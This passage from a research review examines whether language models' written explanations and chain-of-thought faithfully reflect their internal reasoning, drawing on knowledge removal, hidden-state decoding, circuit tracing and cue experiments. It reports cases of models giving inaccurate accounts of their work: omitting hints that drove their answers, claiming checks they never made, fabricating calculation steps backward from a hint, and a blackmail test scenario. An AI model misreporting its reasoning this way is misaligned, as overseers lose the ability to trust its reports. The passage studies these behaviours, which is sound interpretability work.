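Tutek and colleagues compared this method with inserting mistakes in the text, using four small models and four sets of questions. Removing knowledge changed the answer more often in 12 of the 16 combinations. For Llama 3 8B on one set of science questions, it changed the answer in 39.6% of cases, versus 16.2% for inserted mistakes. They treat their figures as a lower bound on faithfulness because, when an answer doesn't change, the training may have failed to remove the knowledge, or the model may have had another way to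 reach the answer.

Some explanations may also pass too easily. The last sentence of a model's reasoning often states its answer, so training against "the director was Swedish, so the answer is Sweden" could push even the shortcut model away from "Sweden". If removing one sentence changes an unrelated answer 4% of the time, a five-sentence explanation has about an 18% chance of passing by accident. This chance is too small to account for most of the results, which ranged from 22% to 71%, but it matters for the lowest ones.

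A pass also doesn't show that the model used the written sentence. The altered model answers without writing anything, so the test concerns the knowledge in its weights. The test therefore works well for *Persona*, where the question is whether the model relied on the director. It works less well for the pencils example because, as Tutek and colleagues acknowledge, arithmetic is harder to remove than facts.

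### Repairs, copying and unfamiliar text

When an edit leaves the answer unchanged, the model may have repaired the reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited correct reasoning from nine open models in seven ways, including adding wrong steps, invented facts and random characters. The models usually still reached the right answer, often after writing something like "wait" or "let me check". In the pencil example, the model with two cancelling errors, given "4 × 12 = 56", might redo the multiplication correctly and answer 30. Judged by its answer alone, it would then look like the model that made a slip, but a researcher could spot the repair by reading the continuation.

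A model can repair an error in its reasoning without suspecting tampering, since it can treat the error as its own. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that models were only slightly able to tell when someone had edited their reasoning. But a model can also misidentify the source of the reasoning. *RFEval* had to present its planted argument to GPT-5.1 as an earlier reply, and the model often criticised it as "the user's reasoning".

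If editing the reasoning changes the answer, the model may only have copied the new answer from the edited text. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026), Qwen3-8B answered questions from supplied passages after writing its reasoning. Replacing the correct answer in that reasoning with the title of an irrelevant passage made 57.7% of right answers wrong. Deleting the step that best matched the supporting evidence did so only 5.4% of the time, perhaps because the model could still read the evidence in the passages. Still, the comparison suggests that a mistake inserted near the end of the reasoning can change the answer without showing that the model used the argument before it.

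Edited text may also be unlike anything the model would write. *Thought Branches* compares handwritten insertions with sentences the model produced when repeatedly sampled at the same point. In a fictional scenario where models sometimes resort to blackmail, handwritten sentences meant to discourage it had little effect on average, but some of the model's own sentences expressing the same kind of thought eliminated the blackmail. Truncation adds no foreign text, so *LIFT* (2025) uses it as a check on other edits. Von Recum and colleagues found that paraphrasing removed expressions of doubt and lowered accuracy, so a wrong answer after paraphrasing doesn't show that the model had hidden information in its original wording.

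A model's written reasoning can influence its answer and still not describe faithfully how the model reached it, since the text may carry the effect of a hint it never mentions. *Thought Branches* gave a model such reasoning without the hint, and the model chose the hinted answer more often when it was given more of the text.

Models may also fail to report the influence afterwards. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes inserting reasoning that changed models' outputs, then asking the models to explain the change. With extreme hints, they failed to acknowledge the inserted reasoning more than 90% of the time. The paper calls this concealment, but if models can barely detect edits, as Napa and colleagues found, many may not have known that the reasoning was inserted.

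### Errors that nobody inserted

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak et al., 2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without editing it or planting a cue. The researchers gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions with opposite answers, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?" Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered "No" when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, reasoning that India is in the northern hemisphere. When the researchers reversed the question, it usually answered "No" again, arguing that "south of" means little for places so far apart.

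They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched a general bias towards "Yes" or "No" on that type of question. The rate of unfaithful pairs was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

If a leaning towards "No" drove the answers, both parts are at fault, since the leaning is a bad reason and the text doesn't mention it. But Arcuschin and colleagues consider that the order of the names might instead lead a model to recall different facts, in which case its text could be a faithful report of bad reasoning. For the typical model, the facts changed but the argument didn't in 52% of the unfaithful pairs, so this could explain about half of them. It can't explain the 18% in which only the argument changed.

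The researchers also examined correct answers to university competition problems. One problem was to find the whole numbers *n* for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a solution for *n* = 1, tried one example for *n* = 2 that failed, and wrote that "careful examination" had ruled out all larger values of *n*. The answer is right, but the text contains no such examination. Shortcuts of this kind appeared in 18.8% of Claude's correct answers without extended reasoning and 4.4% with it.

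The proof is bad, but we can blame the explanation only with evidence that the model didn't reach its answer through this argument. Arcuschin and colleagues report that in separate conversations Claude called 17 of 21 confirmed shortcut steps illogical, but only 88 of its other 1,240 steps. Claude could therefore recognise the error, but it may not have done so while writing the proof. The model's claim of a careful examination is better evidence that the explanation is at fault, since the model probably made no such check.

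Finally, they searched for errors that a model makes in its text and then corrects without saying so. In one problem, Raj has eaten 70 bananas and has twice as many left in a basket. GPT-4o called the number in the basket *y* and wrote *y* = 2 × *y*, which is true only if *y* is zero. Two steps later it used *y* = 2 × 70 = 140, without mentioning the error, and reached the right answer. This looks like the slip in the pencil example.

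Such corrections appeared in at most 0.12% of correct answers to simple word problems and about 2% on harder mathematics. Arcuschin and colleagues report this as a negative result, because the models had probably seen many of the problems in training and might have recalled the answers. The corrections are therefore poor evidence of how models reason through new problems, but the explanations may still be wrong. If GPT-4o recalled the answer to the banana problem, its written working gives a false account of where the answer came from.

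## Sorting bad explanations by what is found in hidden states

When a model explains an answer it has already given, experimenters have no earlier reasoning text to edit, so Bhan and colleagues examine the hidden states the model computed while it read the question. Their method, NeuroFaith, is the most direct published attempt to decide whether a particular bad explanation comes from bad reasoning or bad reporting.

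For the *Persona* question, the method starts with the model's answer and a simple explanation of it. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, completes the sentence "The director of Persona is" using only the explanation. It extracts "Sjöström" if the explanation credits him, or records that no director is named.

The researchers then look for directors in the hidden states using Patchscopes, a technique that turns a hidden state into text without any training. They take the state at the end of the word "Persona" from seven neighbouring layers and copy each one into a new prompt for the same model, "What is the following?", where it replaces a meaningless placeholder. If the state contains the director, the model may reply with something like "Ingmar Bergman was a Swedish film director". The researchers insert each state at two different layers, which gives 14 descriptions per question.

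Finally, they check whether the director named in the explanation appears in any of the 14 descriptions, and count the explanation as faithful if so. They also check whether the true director appears and whether the answer is right.

### The ten cases

These checks define ten cases, five for wrong answers and five for right ones. The table illustrates them with the *Persona* question, using Bhan and colleagues' names for the cases. A "hop" is one step of reasoning, so the first hop goes from the film to its director and the second from the director to a country. The percentages are for Gemma-2-27B, the largest model tested, and come from 1,500 wrong and 1,500 right answers.

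| Director in the explanation | Director found in the hidden states | Answer wrong | Answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sjöström | Neither | Complete reasoning failure: 22.8% | Shortcut learning: 12.8% |
| Sjöström | Bergman | Internal-external reasoning mismatch: 4.4% | Deceptiveness or hallucination: 3.1% |
| Sjöström | Sjöström | First-hop reasoning failure: 17.1% | Alternative reasoning pathway: 6.4% |
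| Bergman | Not Bergman | Explanation-prediction association: 12.5% | Explainer parrot: 15.3% |
| Bergman | Bergman | Second-hop reasoning failure: 43.1% | Reliable oracle: 62.4% |

In a real example from the second row, the model wrongly answered "Jobete Music" and cited Sam Cooke in its explanation. The expected middle fact was Louis Armstrong, and his name appeared in the descriptions of two layers.

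Some of the names imply more than the checks can show. In one published example of "deceptiveness", the model correctly answered "Germany" but its explanation left out the middle fact, *The Lost Honour of Katharina Blum*, which the decoder found in its hidden states. The omission doesn't show that the model hid something, as the name suggests. "Shortcut learning" means that the model never retrieved a middle fact, but the check shows only that the decoder found neither of the two it was looking for.

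### Grouping the bad explanations by blame

The grouping by blame is this report's, not Bhan and colleagues', but its totals and shares are calculated directly from their percentages. In the first three rows of the table, the explanation gives a wrong middle fact or none. These rows cover 44.3% of the explanations for wrong answers and 22.3% of those for right answers, divided as follows.

| What the decoder found | Verdict | Share of bad explanations, answer wrong | Share of bad explanations, answer right |
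|---|---|---|---|
| The same wrong fact | Reasoning fault, faithfully reported | 39% | 29% |
| The true fact | Explanation fault | 10% | 14% |
| Neither | Unresolved | 51% | 57% |

The unresolved group is the largest in both columns, and it makes up more than half of the bad explanations from each of the three smaller models. Explanation faults would account for 61% of the bad explanations if they included all the unresolved cases after wrong answers, and 10% if they included none. The method therefore cannot be used to determine which fault is more common.

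Among the resolved cases, reasoning faults are about four times as common as explanation faults after a wrong answer, but only about twice as common after a right one. A right answer therefore makes it more likely that the explanation is at fault, as in the invented example of a thousand cases.

The "explanation fault" verdict is also incomplete when the answer is wrong. Suppose a model retrieved Bergman, answered "Denmark" and then wrote that Sjöström was the director. It misreported the director, but its reasoning must also have failed somewhere between Bergman and Denmark. These 4.4% of cases are better described as having both faults.

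Some of the unresolved cases may also have both faults, because NeuroFaith looks for only two names. If a model retrieved Tarkovsky but wrote "Sjöström", the decoder might find Tarkovsky, but the case would still count as "neither". If a model retrieved Sjöström but wrote "Bergman", the case would be in the fourth row, where the explanation looks fine.

A "reasoning fault" verdict could also be wrong if the true fact was present alongside the false one, which the definition allows. This seems to have been rare, because the decoder found the true fact after 46.9% of wrong answers overall, and the second and fifth rows already account for about that many.

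### Facts that the decoder misses

The model may have retrieved one of the facts even when the decoder finds neither. Sun notes that methods of this kind depend on assumptions about which hidden states are relevant. NeuroFaith examines one word position and seven layers, a choice based on *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024). The questions also come from that paper.

Biran and colleagues had tested the same decoding technique on six Llama and Pythia models. For each model, they kept only questions that it answered correctly, whose first step it also got right when asked separately, and that it could not answer with part of the prompt missing. The decoder found the middle fact in 46% to 75% of these cases, depending on the model. Their search was much wider than NeuroFaith's because it tried every combination of layers and sampled three descriptions for each.

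Some of the failures may have been real shortcuts that the filter didn't catch. But the decoder also missed final answers that the models were about to write. At the end of the prompt, it found the correct answer in only 71% to 86% of cases. Biran and colleagues attribute the gap to approximations in the decoding.

Misses on this scale could account for many of the unresolved cases. Suppose the decoder finds half of the facts that are present and never reports one that is absent. Then the 17.1% and 4.4% in the table for wrong answers would become 34.2% and 8.8%. Together they would cover 43.0 of the 44.3 points, leaving 1.3 unresolved. If the decoder found 75% of the facts that were present, 15.6 points would remain unresolved. In both calculations, the wrong fact is present about four times as often as the true one, but only because they assume the decoder misses both equally often.

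Results on Socrates, the shortcut-free test that GPT-4o mostly failed, are just as ambiguous. Gemma-2-27B answered only 3.4% of the questions correctly. When it was wrong, 62.1% of its explanations named the true middle fact, but the decoder found that fact in only 8.1% of cases. The model may have retrieved the fact only when writing the explanation, or it may have retrieved it earlier and the decoder missed it. When the answer was right, the decoder found the true fact in 36.4% of cases. This difference suggests that the decoder detects something connected with the answer.

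### Facts that the decoder adds

The decoder can also produce a fact that the model never retrieved while answering. NeuroFaith copies a state from a middle layer into an early layer of the new prompt, which gives the model extra layers to process it. The decoder might therefore turn a state that represented only "the film *Persona*" into "directed by Ingmar Bergman".

Biran and colleagues took questions where a model knew both facts but had failed to combine them, and reran each question with states from later layers copied back into earlier ones. With the best choice of layers, this produced the right answer in 32% to 66% of cases. The extra processing let the models work out answers they had not reached in the original run.

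Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested for this problem using facts about invented people. They taught the facts to the decoding model and took hidden states from a different model that had never seen them, so the decoder should have recovered nothing. Patchscopes still produced the taught facts 24% to 50% of the time. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, because each kind of fact had at most ten possible values and the method makes many attempts per question. When only the model under study had learned such facts, with a larger range of possible values, the decoder recovered none of them.

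In NeuroFaith, the model decodes its own hidden states, so the decoder has no knowledge that the model lacks. But it can still draw on knowledge that the model did not use for the answer. One question asks for the father of Carol Chomsky's spouse. A Gemma model correctly answered "William Chomsky" but explained that her husband was Morris Halle. The decoder found her actual husband, Noam Chomsky, in the hidden states, so the method classifies this as a fault in the explanation.

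That may be right, but the decoded state comes from the end of the name "Carol Chomsky". A model asked to describe someone with that surname could easily write about the most famous Chomsky, even if it hadn't worked out whom Carol married. The model might also have chosen William because of the surname.

### Facts that are present but unused

Even a fact the model retrieved may have had no effect on the answer. When Biran and colleagues looked at questions that models got wrong despite having learned both facts, the decoder found the middle fact in 41% to 78% of cases. They suggest that the models often retrieve it too late, after the layers that could have used it.

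*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) gives a clearer example. Shi trained models on changed facts, such as a person's new citizenship. The models could state the new fact 97% to 100% of the time, but they correctly answered only about 30% of questions that required a further step, such as naming the head of state of the person's country. In Qwen2.5-7B, the hidden state from which the second step reads the country was usually still closer to the old country than the new one. When Shi replaced that state with the model's own representation of the new country, accuracy on one form of the questions rose from 21–28% to about 55%.

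If such a model explained its answer, it might correctly state that the person is a citizen of Japan while its answer depended on the old country. If the decoder also found Japan somewhere in the hidden states, NeuroFaith would classify this as a second-hop failure, although the second step would have worked properly on the wrong country.

The reverse can also happen. In vision models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found hidden states that changed the answer when copied between runs, even though probes could read little about the count from them.

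Bhan and colleagues used hints to check NeuroFaith's verdicts, in a test related to Zaman and Srivastava's work with planted facts. They told the model the middle fact, for example that Ingmar Bergman directed *Persona*, before repeating a question it had got wrong. The hint should help more if the model had named Sjöström than if it had already named Bergman. If NeuroFaith's verdicts are informative, this difference should be larger among explanations it counts as faithful than among those it doesn't.

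It was greater for all three Gemma models. Another test supplied the second fact, and a third changed the second step of the question. Across the three tests and three models, eight of the nine scores were in the expected direction, although one of the eight was close to zero. NeuroFaith's verdicts therefore seem to carry some information on average, but a single verdict could still be wrong.

### Removing a concept from the hidden states

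For classification, Bhan and colleagues use a version of the method that tests whether the model relied on a concept. The models labelled news articles by subject and contract clauses by legal function. An explanation might say that an article belongs under "world" because it discusses economic trends. The researchers represent "economic trends" as a direction in the hidden states, the average state for texts that contain the concept minus the average for texts that don't.

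They then subtract this direction from the model's states in eleven steps, from none of it to all of it, and measure the probability of the chosen label at each step. If the probability falls steadily, the label depended on the concept. (The printed formula instead counts a concept when removing it makes the label more likely, presumably because of a sign error.) The faithfulness score is the share of the concepts named in the explanation that the label depended on. In one example, an explanation of a contract clause named three concepts and the label depended on two of them, so the explanation scored 0.67.

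The table gives the average scores for two of the four models.

| Model and texts | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B, news | 74.0% | 72.4% |
| Gemma-2-27B, contracts | 53.0% | 31.6% |
| Mistral-7B, news | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral-7B, contracts | 94.8% | 84.4% |

When Gemma mislabels a news article, most of the concepts it cites did contribute to the label, so an engineer who finds an odd explanation has some reason to check the model's reasoning first. For mislabeled contracts, most of the cited concepts made no measurable difference to the label, so the explanation is more suspect.

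These averages cover only concepts that the explanations mention, so they can't show whether an explanation left out an important one. Removing one concept may also remove part of another because, for example, texts about companies are often also about financial markets.

Bhan and colleagues confuse faithfulness with plausibility in one of their arguments for the method's reliability. They point out that the method often marks explanations as unfaithful when the explanations link the concept "companies" to the label "world", an association they call counterintuitive. But a model could have labelled an article "world" because it mentioned companies, and an explanation that gave this reason would be faithful.

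### Detecting and steering unfaithful explanations

Decoding every case takes time, so Bhan and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the verdict. They gave each model the question, its answer and its explanation, and recorded the hidden state at the end. At each layer, they subtracted the average state for unfaithful explanations from the average for faithful ones to get a direction, and they classified new explanations by a vote across layers. The probe's F1 scores ranged from 61.1% to 74.5%, depending on the model and the task.

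This result is modest. On a balanced set, labeling every explanation faithful would give an F1 of 67%, if the score is calculated for the faithful class. The probe was also trained on NeuroFaith's verdicts, so it may have learned to repeat the decoder's mistakes.

The directions also differ between tasks. In Gemma-2-27B, the news and contracts directions had a cosine similarity of up to 0.49, but for two-step questions and contracts the strongest similarity was −0.37. If the model had a single internal signal that an explanation is faithful, the latter two directions should not point partly in opposite ways.

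To make the models' explanations more faithful, the researchers then added the direction for the two-step questions to the models' hidden states, a technique called *steering*. Overall, steering made 8.7% to 11.1% of unfaithful explanations faithful, depending on the model. Results for Gemma-2-27B varied greatly between cases.

| Original explanation | Answer wrong | Answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact or none given, true fact found inside | 19.7% | 40.4% |
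| Wrong fact or none given, neither found inside | 9.3% | 10.9% |
| True fact given but not found inside | 5.3% | 1.3% |

Steering worked best when the hidden states already contained the true fact. In the Chomsky example, the steered explanation correctly named Noam Chomsky as the husband. The 40.4% is only about 19 of 47 explanations, but the pattern also holds for the two smaller Gemma models, with 39.5% and 57.8% when the true fact was present.

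This is consistent with the model having the right fact and failing to report it. But steering might have worked by making the model more truthful, without giving it better access to its own reasoning. A more truthful model would name Noam Chomsky regardless of how it had reached its answer. Steering against a direction associated with hallucination did almost as well overall, and better in this case for Gemma-2-27B, at 48.9%.

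Truthfulness can't explain all of the improvement, though. Where the decoder had found neither fact, steering changed some explanations from one wrong fact to another, and the new one appeared in the hidden states. This also suggests that some of the unresolved cases involved a third fact that NeuroFaith hadn't checked for. If the model had used that fact, both its reasoning and its original explanation were at fault.

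### A traced sum

Researchers can try to trace the steps that led to an answer, instead of searching for a known name. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million *features*, units that often respond to a recognisable thing such as a place or a kind of number. They then traced which features influenced one another and the output.

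Researchers found that the model used two parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the result, combining "near 36" and "near 60" into "near 92". The other used the last digits, since adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave the correct answer, 95.

When asked how it got that answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers also traced the answer in this longer conversation and found the same features, so the different prompt had not made the model switch to the school method.

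The reasoning was sound and the answer was right, so this is an explanation fault. A reader would be unlikely to notice it, because the explanation is plausible and its arithmetic is correct. The explanation is also partly faithful, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9 to find the last digit. But the trace does not support its claim that the model carried and added the tens separately.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the mismatch comes from training, because the model learned its explanations from people but had to develop its own way of adding. If so, similar mismatches are likely wherever people's usual account of a task differs from the method a model has learned.

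The same article describes a worse case, in which researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number. Claude claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that led there. In that case both the reasoning and the explanation are at fault, because the hint was a poor reason for the answer and the written steps presented the answer as the result of a calculation.

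Traces can also show whether a model used an intermediate fact. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed its features for Texas and activated those for California, it answered "Sacramento", so the answer depended on the state. They also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin, bypassing Texas, that was active at the same time. An explanation that cited only Texas would therefore be faithful but incomplete, a possibility NeuroFaith's ten cases don't include.

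Such traces remain hard to obtain. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying traces for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are successes. Because the traced copy is only approximate, a step missing from it might still occur in the real model. Changing features in the real model can confirm that a step matters, but not that the trace includes every step. According to Anthropic, a person needed several hours to understand the trace of a prompt of a few dozen words.

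## Testing whether the explanation has access to what drove the decision

The trace of 36 + 59 showed that Claude's explanation misdescribed its method, but not how that happened. The hidden states that produced 95 may have had no influence on the explanation, so the model wrote what people usually say about sums. Or the model may have had access to information about its real method while writing the explanation, but failed to put it into words.

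Eftekharizadeh tested for this kind of influence where the cause of the answer is known, using 2,116 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. A sentence before each question stated that a domain expert had concluded that a particular wrong option was the answer. This cue raised the share of answers choosing that option by 68.3 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, 63.8 in Llama-3.2-3B and 65.0 in Qwen3-8B. But when the prompt continued "Why did you choose (B)? Because", the three models' explanations attributed the answer to the expert only 1.8%, 0.4% and 6.4% of the time.

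Because an explanation may depend on the cue without naming it, Eftekharizadeh intervened on the hidden states behind the explanation while keeping the answer fixed. The prompt always gave the expert's recommended option as the answer, so an intervention could change only the explanation. The drawback is that a model that had not followed the cue then had to justify an answer it hadn't chosen.

Eftekharizadeh measured how each intervention changed the model's probabilities for the first word of the explanation. A score of 1 means the probabilities moved as far as they do when the experimenter rewrites the cue to name a different wrong option, and 0 means they didn't move in that direction. Small influences show up on this scale even when the written explanation stays the same, as it nearly always did. But because the answer stays at B, rewriting the cue from B to C also turns an expert who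 agrees with the answer into one who disagrees. An effect could therefore come from whether the expert agrees with the answer rather than which option the expert names.

### Three tests and their controls

One test checks whether a few components of the network carry most of the cue's effect. In earlier work with a different cue, the 24 most important of 476 components recovered 91% of the effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as random components of the same kind. For the explanation, the ratio was similar, at 2.42 on one set of questions. But some components matter for almost any text, whether or not they carry the cue, so Eftekharizadeh required a ratio of at least 2 on a separate set of questions and an average effect at least twice as large as its spread. The ratio was 1.85, just below the threshold, but the effect was only 0.57 times its spread, which suggests that it was too weak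 for the test to locate.

Another test copies hidden states from the run that produced the answer into the run that produces the explanation. In a first attempt, on 40 questions with Qwen3-1.7B, the copied states moved the score by nearly the same amount whether they came from a run with the true cue (0.194) or the other cue (0.189). Both shifts were about a fifth the size of the effect of rewriting the cue. If the copied states had carried information about which option the expert named into the explanation run, the two shifts should have clearly differed.

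The shift came from an alignment mistake that had put states from the cue's words onto words of the question. Eftekharizadeh corrected this with a neutral sentence of the same length as the cue. The difference between the two sources was then −0.0017, with a 95% interval from −0.041 to 0.022, so the test could still have missed a contribution of a few percent. In a further check, the expert recommended an option that didn't exist. The score changed by about 0.05, again regardless of which cue the copied states came from. Anyone who measured only the size of the change could have mistaken it for evidence that the cue had reached the explanation.

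The main test was an attempt to isolate the cue within a hidden state. Eftekharizadeh compared the state at the end of the question, where the model is about to answer, under different cues and used the differences to compute a direction for each pair of options, such as B and C. The directions predicted the differences on new questions with an R² of about 0.95, where 1 would be perfect. Eftekharizadeh then either erased the part of the state along the direction or replaced it with its value under the other cue. The table gives each effect as a percentage of the effect of rewriting the cue.

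| Model | R² | Erasing | Replacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.94 | 0.00% | −0.02% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.97 | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.95 | 0.28% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.94 | −0.06% | 0.05% |

Two controls went through the same steps. One was a random direction that matched the typical spread of the hidden states. The other came from the same fitting procedure after Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels recording which option each cue named. To pass, the cue's direction had to have an effect distinguishable from zero, and the control's effect had to be reliably less than half as large.

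The effect was largest in Llama-3.2-3B, at 0.28%, and exceeded the random direction's effect in all three repetitions. But the scrambled direction, with edits of about the same size, reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so beating the random direction is not enough to show that the explanation draws on the cue.

The scrambled control may be too strict, though. Its direction is still a mixture of real differences between hidden states under different cues, so it may carry some information about the expert's choice. If so, erasing that direction could remove part of the cue, and the large effect of erasing it would not be evidence of a general disturbance. Eftekharizadeh presents the control as a stress test, partly because the scrambling also changed which pairs of options occurred in the data.

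### Why failure shows only that access is "not established"

Eftekharizadeh draws no conclusion from these failures about whether the explanations have access to the cue. The interventions changed either whole components or one direction at one position, so they would miss information spread over several words or stored in a more complicated form. The main test also used the layer where the cue was easiest to decode, the second or third, which is still close to the words of the prompt. The model may use the information later in a different form.

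The cue could also have reached the explanation by a simpler route, because the sentence about the expert remained in the prompt and the model could read it again while writing. Rewriting that sentence does change the probabilities for the explanation's first word, since otherwise there would be nothing to scale the scores by. Some information about the cue therefore reaches the explanation, even if its effect is small, but the tests did not detect it passing through the hidden states left over from the decision.

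A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, did pass. Replacing the cue's value had an effect of 0.05%, and both controls had less than half that effect in every repetition. But the edits along the cue's direction were about three times as large as those along the scrambled direction and twelve times as large as those along the random one. If effects grow in proportion to the size of the edit, then with equal edits the scrambled direction would have had roughly 40% to 65% of the cue's effect, which would put the pass in doubt. Eftekharizadeh reports the result as a pass under the rules set in advance, but not as a clean demonstration of access.

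Results from the same model show why those rules were useful. On a preliminary set of questions, erasing the cue's direction had an apparent effect of 0.18%, with an interval that excluded zero, but on the final set the estimate was −0.06% and the interval included zero.

### A test of shared computation

If a report draws on what drove a decision, some of the parts of the network that matter for the decision should also matter for the report. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) tested this idea in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They trained open Qwen3 models on a task adapted from Plunkett and colleagues, in which a model learns to choose on behalf of invented characters with random preferences. The models saw only choices and were not trained to report the preferences behind them.

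Early in training, the 32-billion-parameter model's choices already followed the planted preferences closely, with a correlation of 0.82, but the weights it reported correlated at only about 0.25 with the weights its choices revealed. Later in the same run, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. This gave the researchers two versions of one model that chose similarly but differed greatly in how well they described their choices.

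Atkinson and colleagues first removed the changes that training had made, one layer after another. The version with accurate reports depended on changes five or six layers earlier than the other version did. They suggest that the parts of the network that put information into words can use a preference only if it arrives early enough. In a stronger experiment, they controlled which layers training could change. A 14-billion-parameter model with 40 layers reported badly when training could change all of them, but much better when it could change only the first 10, 15 or 20. Restricting the changes to later layers didn't help, so the improvement wasn't simply due to training fewer weights.

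The researchers then taught both versions of the large model the preferences of new characters, one at a time, by training small sets of additional weights. They estimated how much each part of the added weights contributed to the choice and to the report, and calculated the similarity between the two sets of estimates. This resembles the earlier comparisons, but with parts of the network instead of input words. Across 32 characters, the average similarity was 0.34 for the version with accurate reports and 0.08 for the other.

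These contributions are estimates, so the researchers also tested them by intervention. They ranked the added weight matrices by importance for one task, switched on only the highest-ranked ones and ran the model on the other task. The version with accurate reports needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover a given share of the full effect.

The results for the new characters do not amount to 32 independent results, because all the accurate reports came from additions to one underlying model and all the inaccurate ones from additions to another. Any other difference between the two models could have contributed. Among 100 characters within the earlier version alone, similarity correlated only weakly with the accuracy of the reports (0.197, with an interval from 0.006 to 0.375). The scores of the two groups also overlap. Atkinson and colleagues accept that their method separates groups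 of models and cannot judge an individual one.

Eftekharizadeh agrees with Atkinson and colleagues that a correct report isn't enough, because the report must also depend causally on what drove the decision. Their results don't contradict each other, since a preference learned over many training examples may leave different traces from those left by a sentence in a prompt. But Atkinson and colleagues treat high similarity as sufficient evidence of accurate reporting, while shared components alone would not meet Eftekharizadeh's standard. A component might help with both tasks by recognising that the question concerns Gregor Samsa, one of the characters, without containing any of his preferences.

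The comparison with inaccurate models partly answers this objection, since those models must recognise Gregor Samsa too. A more specific control would use two sets of additional weights that differ in a single preference, such as whether Samsa likes quiet washing machines. Copying the important parts from one set into the other should reverse that preference in both the model's choices and its reports.

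### Missing access, poor wording and withholding

An explanation fault can arise in at least three ways. Suppose a model chose B because of the expert but said it did so because B fit the clues best.

| Kind of fault | What happened | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing access | No information about the expert's influence reached the computation that wrote the explanation | Changing the hidden states that carry this influence alters the answer but no kind of report |
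| Poor wording | The information arrived, but the text expressed it badly or stopped too soon | A simpler format, such as a rating, brings it out |
| Withholding | The model could have expressed it, but a learned tendency kept it out of the text | The report changes when an admission is less discreditable |

Poor wording, lack of access and withholding each need a different fix. Asking for more detail may fix poor wording, but a model without access to what drove its decision would only produce a longer guess. A model can also withhold the reason without intending to deceive. Training could produce this behavior by rewarding answers that don't mention hints, as GPT-4o's grades would have done in the experiment by Chua and Evans.

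In the expert experiment, the sentence about the expert was in the prompt, so the only information the model might lack is that this sentence decided its answer. An outside reader of the prompt would also lack that information but could still guess correctly that the expert had mattered. So an explanation that names the expert doesn't prove that the model had access to what drove its decision.

Qwen3-8B, for example, named the expert in 3.1% of explanations when it had followed the cue and in 16.7% when it had resisted. When it had resisted, it was explaining an answer it hadn't chosen, so naming the expert can't have been an accurate report of why it chose that answer. But these mentions do show that the model could refer to the expert in this format, so poor wording is unlikely to account for all the omissions. The limit of 48 tokens (words or parts of words) may still have cut some explanations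 short. A search of 8,464 explanations found eight references to the expert that the automatic count had missed, and seven of them broke off just before the word for the expert.

Finding the right information in a hidden state doesn't show which kind of fault occurred. When NeuroFaith decodes "Bergman" from the hidden states for a question but the explanation names Sjöström, the decoded name may never have influenced the explanation, or it may have been lost or suppressed later.

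### Asking a model whether its hidden states changed

A more direct test of access is to alter a model's hidden states and ask it whether anything has changed. Ferrara (2026) did this in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* with eight open models of up to 15 billion parameters. Each altered run had a matching unaltered run, which matters because a model may give the same reply either way. Mistral 7B reported a change in 94.9% of altered runs, but also in 89.5% of unaltered ones.

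Ferrara scored the reports by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unaltered one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and the largest set of tests, 11,216 pairs of runs from two models, gave 0.5007. None of the eight models reliably distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered that nothing had changed in all 94 altered runs and all 96 unaltered runs with a usable reply, so its answers had an AUROC of 0.500. But its stated confidence averaged 62% in altered runs and 86% in unaltered ones. Confidence alone distinguished the two kinds of run with an AUROC of 0.647 (interval 0.572 to 0.723). This was the highest of eight results, and Ferrara did not correct for that selection.

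The hidden states contained much clearer evidence of the alteration. A probe distinguished altered from unaltered states in this model with 95.8% accuracy at the layer Ferrara had altered. At two later layers, it made no mistakes on 48 test cases. Ferrara also trained a copy of the model to report such changes, and the copy answered correctly in all 100 new altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones, so the test can detect accurate reports.

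Ferrara concludes that the failure lies in the path from the hidden state to the report. That fits missing access, since the information was in the network and the answer didn't depend on it. But the other two faults could also produce the constant "no". A yes-or-no answer hides any influence too weak to change it, and a model might have learned to deny such changes regardless of what it detects. The trained copy doesn't settle this, because training may have created a connection that the original lacked.

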